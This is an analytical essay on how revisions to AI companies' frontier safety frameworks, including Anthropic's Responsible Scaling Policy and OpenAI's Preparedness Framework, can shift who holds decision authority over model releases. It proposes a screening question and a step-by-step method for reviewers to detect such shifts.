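SaferAI's 65 criteria are more detailed, but scores based on them can also miss a change in who decides. One criterion covers whether a company has defined how it decides to proceed with a model, including who makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon 75% each on it. Anthropic relies on two executives acting together and OpenAI on one whom the board can overrule, so a company could switch from one arrangement to the other and keep its score.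 OpenAI also scored 90% each for its advisory group and board-level oversight under version 2 of its framework, in which the board no longer automatically received the group's recommendations. Those scores may be fair for that version, but they can't show what changed from the previous one.

SaferAI caught one change of this kind. Google DeepMind revised its framework during the study, and Stelling and colleagues recorded that the new version replaced the named councils with an "appropriate governance function". They treated this as a loss of transparency and lowered one score. They could compare who decided under each version because they happened to have both texts, but none of the criteria required that comparison.

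Careful readers can overlook a change in authority even when they are looking for changes. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund list six changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, including changes to the pause commitment, the security standards and the risk categories. None of the six is about who decides. They write that Anthropic "maintains" its governance commitments, and don't mention that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had lost their right to be told about deployment decisions in advance. Yet they were interested in who decides, since they suggest that Anthropic should require board sign-off for models above a certain capability level.

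They also summarize the new rule as requiring approval from the board and the trust whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that approval only if marginal risk plays a "major role", and no changelog entry mentions a change to this passage, so version 3.0 probably had the same condition. This easy slip makes the two executives look more constrained than they are.

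### A proposed wording

Since neither rubric contains the question, the wording here is a proposal and not an established standard:

> Does this revision change who holds any decision right, when they can use it, or what it lets them do, compared with the text now in force? Decision rights include the rights to interpret the framework, amend it, and choose the people who decide.

The word "any" matters because a reviewer who thinks only about releases will miss the power to determine capabilities or to commission an outside review. The last three rights are named because they often appear in a closing governance section that looks like routine administration.

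A reviewer can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and should treat "unclear" as "yes". Otherwise, a company could avoid the question by deleting the decision-maker's name from its framework. The answer was unclear after Google DeepMind removed its councils from its framework, because nobody outside the company could tell whether the same people were still deciding.

This is a *screening question*, which every reviewer asks about every revision in the same words. Reviewers use it to find the revisions that need a closer look. A "yes" does not mean the framework has got better or worse.

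### How to work out the answer

1. Get the full text of both versions, with footnotes and appendices, and any other document that gives someone power over the same decisions.
2. List every decision right in each version. For each, record the decision, the holder, the kind of right, when the holder can use it, and what happens if the holder does nothing. Include decisions that the text assigns to nobody.
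3. Match the two lists by decision, not by clause number or heading.
4. Mark each pair as unchanged, changed or unclear, and mark any right that appears in only one list as new or gone.
5. For each change, record the direction on five points: independence from commercial pressure, access to evidence, timing, power to stop, and the number of consents needed.
6. If any right has changed or become unclear, answer "yes" and pass the list to whoever will do the closer review.

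The company's own account of its changes is a useful start but a poor substitute for the second step. Anthropic's update page links marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which moved the most authority. The changelog describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post. Headings don't help much either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 both have a section called "Selecting external reviewers" in the same place, but between those versions the trust gained the power to approve the selection.

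A reviewer can find most of the rights by searching for verbs such as "approve", "determine", "consult", "notify" and "share". "We" needs care because it can be used without naming who decides, as it is in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The reviewer can list the holder of that right as "nobody named".

It helps if two people make the lists separately and then compare them. Alaga and colleagues warn that two people can read an imprecise commitment and form different ideas of what the company has promised. If two careful readers disagree about who holds a right, the text is ambiguous on that point, and whoever has the power to interpret it effectively holds the right.

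To judge *independence*, one of the five directions in step 5, a reviewer can borrow the conditions Anthropic sets for its outside reviewers. Neither the people who do the review nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The review team also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Almost every executive would fail these conditions, so a reviewer can't require deciders to meet them, but can check whether the new decider comes closer to meeting them than the old one did.

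*Access to evidence* depends on whether the holder sees the test results or only a summary, and whether this information arrives automatically or on request. *Timing* concerns whether the holder acts before the model is in use, when a refusal still causes little disruption. A holder has *power to stop* if refusing or not acting prevents the release. For the *number of consents*, a reviewer counts the people who must each agree and notes whether one of them appoints another.

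A reviewer shouldn't add the five directions into a score. If a committee gains better reports but loses its veto, the two changes would cancel out in the score, even though the committee can no longer prevent a release.

### Ways to move authority without naming a new decider

The easiest changes to find replace one title with another. Drafters can produce much the same effect in other ways, and a reviewer needs to check for each of them:

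| Change | What may have moved | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive" becomes "the chief executive or a designee" | The decision itself, to anyone the chief executive picks | Who is eligible, and who hears of the choice |
| "With the approval of" becomes "in consultation with" | A veto | Whether the decider must wait for a reply or answer it |
| Approval becomes notice, or notice "before" becomes notice "promptly after" | The chance to object in time | Whether the company can act before the notice arrives |
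| "Will notify" becomes "may notify" | The right to be told | Who now decides whether to tell |
| Someone new appoints, pays or removes the decider | Influence over every decision that person makes | Who decides on reappointment, and when |
| Someone new interprets the terms | Every case in which the wording is arguable | Which other rights depend on a disputed term |
| A deadline or default rule appears or disappears | The outcome when nobody decides | Whether silence blocks a release or allows it |

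The word "or" makes it unclear who decides, even when the alternative isn't a designee. Naver, a South Korean internet company, assigns final decisions to "the board (or the risk management committee)", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. If management can choose between the two, it can take a doubtful model to whichever is more likely to approve it. At Cohere, another developer, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. Outsiders at least know who holds that authority, and would notice if a later version named somebody else.

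A change in who is told of a decision can shift decision authority, even if it looks like a matter of style. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version had changed this to "we may notify". The police no longer had a right to be told, because the company could now decide whether to notify them, and there was no indication of who would make that decision.

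Some of the power over a decider comes from outside the framework. The trust's power over Anthropic's board, for example, comes from the company's share structure, as NDTV Profit explains. If Anthropic changed its share classes, the directors who approve the next version of the policy might answer to someone else without any change to the policy. Step 1 therefore includes documents other than the framework.

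The last row of the table probably gets the least attention, but its effect can be very large. In the earlier invented example, the strict decider clears 8% of dangerous models and blocks 28% of safe ones. Now suppose that decider is a committee with time to judge only an arbitrary half of the models it receives.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if the committee finds the safeguards sufficient | 4% | 64% |
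| Release unless the committee objects within two weeks | 54% | 14% |

The committee, its standard and its evidence are the same in both rows. Under the first rule, models the committee never reviews stay unreleased, while under the second they are all released. The first rule is not a good arrangement either, because it holds back nearly two-thirds of the safe models, and a company in that position should give the committee more staff. But a drafter who changed "only if" to "unless" could truthfully say that the committee still decided every case it considered.

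Real frameworks differ in what happens by default when nobody acts. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, inaction led to stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot "filibuster", the group's inaction does not block a decision. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens to models already in use if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decline to approve a Risk Report.

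### The question applied to three revisions

For Anthropic's 2024 change on evaluations, its version 3.2, and OpenAI's move from the beta framework to version 2, the answer is "yes" each time. The directions differ a good deal:

| | Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0: board stops approving the tests | Anthropic, version 3.1 to 3.2: more power for the LTBT | OpenAI, beta to version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
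| Independence | Lower: two executives judge the case | Higher: the trustees hold no equity | Lower: management appoints the advisory group without having to consult the board |
| Access to evidence | Higher: the deciders see actual results and criticism of them | Higher: regular briefings, and outside reviews on request | Mixed: standard reports for the advisory group, fewer for the board |
| Timing | Mixed: judgement comes after the results, not before | Slightly earlier, through the briefings | Later for the board |
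| Power to stop | Lower for the board | No change | No change on paper |
| Number of consents | Mixed: the board's consent to the tests goes, and two executives must agree on the conclusion | No change for releases; one more for choosing reviewers | No change: one executive decides |

The first column shows why a reviewer shouldn't try to reach a verdict at the screening stage. Anthropic moved a judgement away from directors and towards executives who answer for revenue. In the same update, according to the changelog in version 3.4, it added internal criticism and outside expert input to its assessments, so whoever judged the case would have more information. The timing could also count either way. People who wait for the results before deciding have more information and can use better tests than a director who approved tests a year in advance. But they also know which product they would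 be delaying, which gives them a temptation the director didn't have.

Version 3.2 made nothing worse on any of the five points. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and the revision gave them more information and a say in who checks the company's work. Anthropic says the revision also "formalizes" regular briefings, so some may already have been happening. A reviewer would still answer "yes", but could finish the closer review quickly.

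Both versions of OpenAI's framework give the board the same power to reverse decisions, so a reviewer who checked only for that power would miss the board's loss of information. The reviewer would find that loss under evidence and timing, but only if the list included rights to be informed.

### Why ask it separately?

Adding a line about authority to the existing questions on thresholds and safeguards may not be enough, because a reviewer can answer those questions accurately and stop there. In version 3.2, Anthropic changed no capability threshold or required safeguard, so a reviewer who asked only about those would report "no change."

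With the other two revisions, the reviewer would get a "yes" because of other changes, Anthropic's to its thresholds and OpenAI's to its standard for releasing a model. Those changes were large and gave reviewers plenty to discuss. The end of the board's approval of tests is in part of one sentence in Anthropic's changelog, under a heading about testing. A question only about authority makes the reviewer go back and look for that change after dealing with the thresholds.

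Another reason to assess a change of decider separately is that it may improve one thing and damage another. A reviewer can often say whether a new threshold covers more models or fewer, but a single grade that combined a change of decider with thresholds and safeguards would hide both of its effects. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria have equal weight although they are unlikely to be equally important. With equal weights, a company could lose a veto, explain its testing better, and keep the same grade.

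The strongest reason is the power to amend. Suppose the invented company makes only one change, letting the chief executive amend the framework without the board's approval. At first, the safety committee still judges the safeguards and every threshold stays the same. But the chief executive can now remove the committee's veto whenever he chooses. If he does, a reviewer will find that he followed the amendment procedure. The board could have prevented this only by rejecting the first revision, which was the last to need its approval.

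Someone has to ask whether a revision moves decision authority before the company adopts it. Outsiders usually can't. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect, which may leave no time to comment. Inside the company, the person or body about to lose a right is a better choice than whoever runs the framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the framework but also proposes the changes and may gain or lose power from them. The current holder of the right knows how much it matters and has a strong reason to read the new text closely. If that holder is a committee of employees who are reluctant to complain, the board should also get the list of changes.

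Under their "Expert review" indicator, Alaga and colleagues recommend that independent experts examine a framework while the company is drafting it and again whenever the company updates it. These reviews are a natural place to ask whether decision authority has moved, and the experts could ask this before grading the framework.

### Would it flag too many harmless changes?

Companies often reorganise. A safety team changes its name, two committees merge, or a vice-president takes over a colleague's duties during a long absence. If every such change triggers a review, people will start filling in the form without thinking and will miss an important one.

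Anthropic's record gives some idea of the burden. The company has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Going by the changelog and a comparison of the texts, four revisions clearly changed a decision right (2.0, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4). Version 3.1, which altered how the company uses staff feedback, arguably did, and the other three appear not to have. The question would therefore have led to four or five closer reviews in under three years, at the company that has revised its framework most visibly. Most reorganisations never reach the published text, so they wouldn't trigger the question.

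Reviewers can clear many of the remaining flags by checking whether the new holder could allow anything that the old one could have stopped. If the Safety Committee becomes the Safety Council, with the same members, powers and reports, the reviewer notes this in a line and moves on. For larger changes, the company can follow the practice under Britain's Licence Condition 36 and grade each one by the harm that could result from getting it wrong. Reviewers will still spend an hour or two on some harmless changes, but this seems worthwhile because missing a harmful one can leave the wrong person in charge of every later model.

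### Would it discourage improvements?

This objection is more serious. A company that wants to give its trust more power has to answer the same question as one that wants to take power away, and it may decide not to bother. It may also conclude that the safest text names no decision-maker.

Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. In the same way, if a "yes" to the screening question led to a public reprimand or a three-month delay, drafters would soon learn to write revisions that produced a "no". The consequence of a "yes" therefore has to be small. A few hours of reading and a short published explanation are enough to make the change visible, and few companies would abandon a good reform to avoid them.

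Revisions that only add a check could also take effect at once, with the closer review to follow. Version 3.2 would qualify, because it gave the trust new rights without taking any from the board. This shortcut needs a limit, since an added check can also do harm. For example, requiring a fourth signature to release a fix for a dangerous model would make users less safe by delaying the fix.

Treating "unclear" as "yes" catches a company that removes names from its framework, but not one that never named anybody. If every version leaves every decision to "senior leadership", a reviewer who compares versions will correctly find no change. A rubric that grades a single version works better in that case, because the framework would score badly on Ownership from the start. Reviewers therefore still need such rubrics alongside the screening question.

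### Would it reward committees that exist only on paper?

A company could pass any test of this kind by creating a committee with a veto, early access to evidence and a distinguished chair. The reviewer would record improvements on all five points, but the chief executive could then appoint friends who approve everything.

The question would record such a change as an increase in formal authority, and a company might then advertise the result, which is a good reason to keep the list of directions out of any public score. In the closer review, the reviewer has to ask about real authority: who appoints the members, what they read before their last decision, how long they had, and whether anyone changed a model's safeguards because of them. Alaga and colleagues cover part of this under Autonomy and another indicator, *Access to resources*, which includes time, information and political capital.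 They also describe grading by survey, by Delphi study (in which experts revise their grades after discussing them) and by audit. Only an audit gives graders access to confidential information and key staff, which they would need to find out whether a committee does any work.

Authority can also move in practice without a revision, so someone should check once a year who actually made the last few decisions and whether they were the people the framework names. Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedural compliance could cover this, since who approved a Risk Report and when they did so are procedural facts.

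Even a weak committee's veto is there for a more stubborn member to use later, so abolishing it is worth an explanation.

### What should follow a "yes"?

Four revisions of Anthropic's policy clearly changed a decision right, and they show the range of what a "yes" can mean. Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 each improved some things and weakened others. Version 3.4 reduced the number of staff who see the full Risk Report, for a reason that may well be sound. Reading "yes" as "weakened" would be plainly wrong for version 3.2 and would oversimplify the other three.

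In the closer review, the reviewer asks the company why it made the change, what the new decision-maker can allow that the old one could have stopped, and whether a smaller change would have served the same purpose. The last question is often the most useful. Anthropic's 2024 change and OpenAI's version 2 both had practical reasons, but in each case a smaller change could have met the same needs and left the directors more of their old role.
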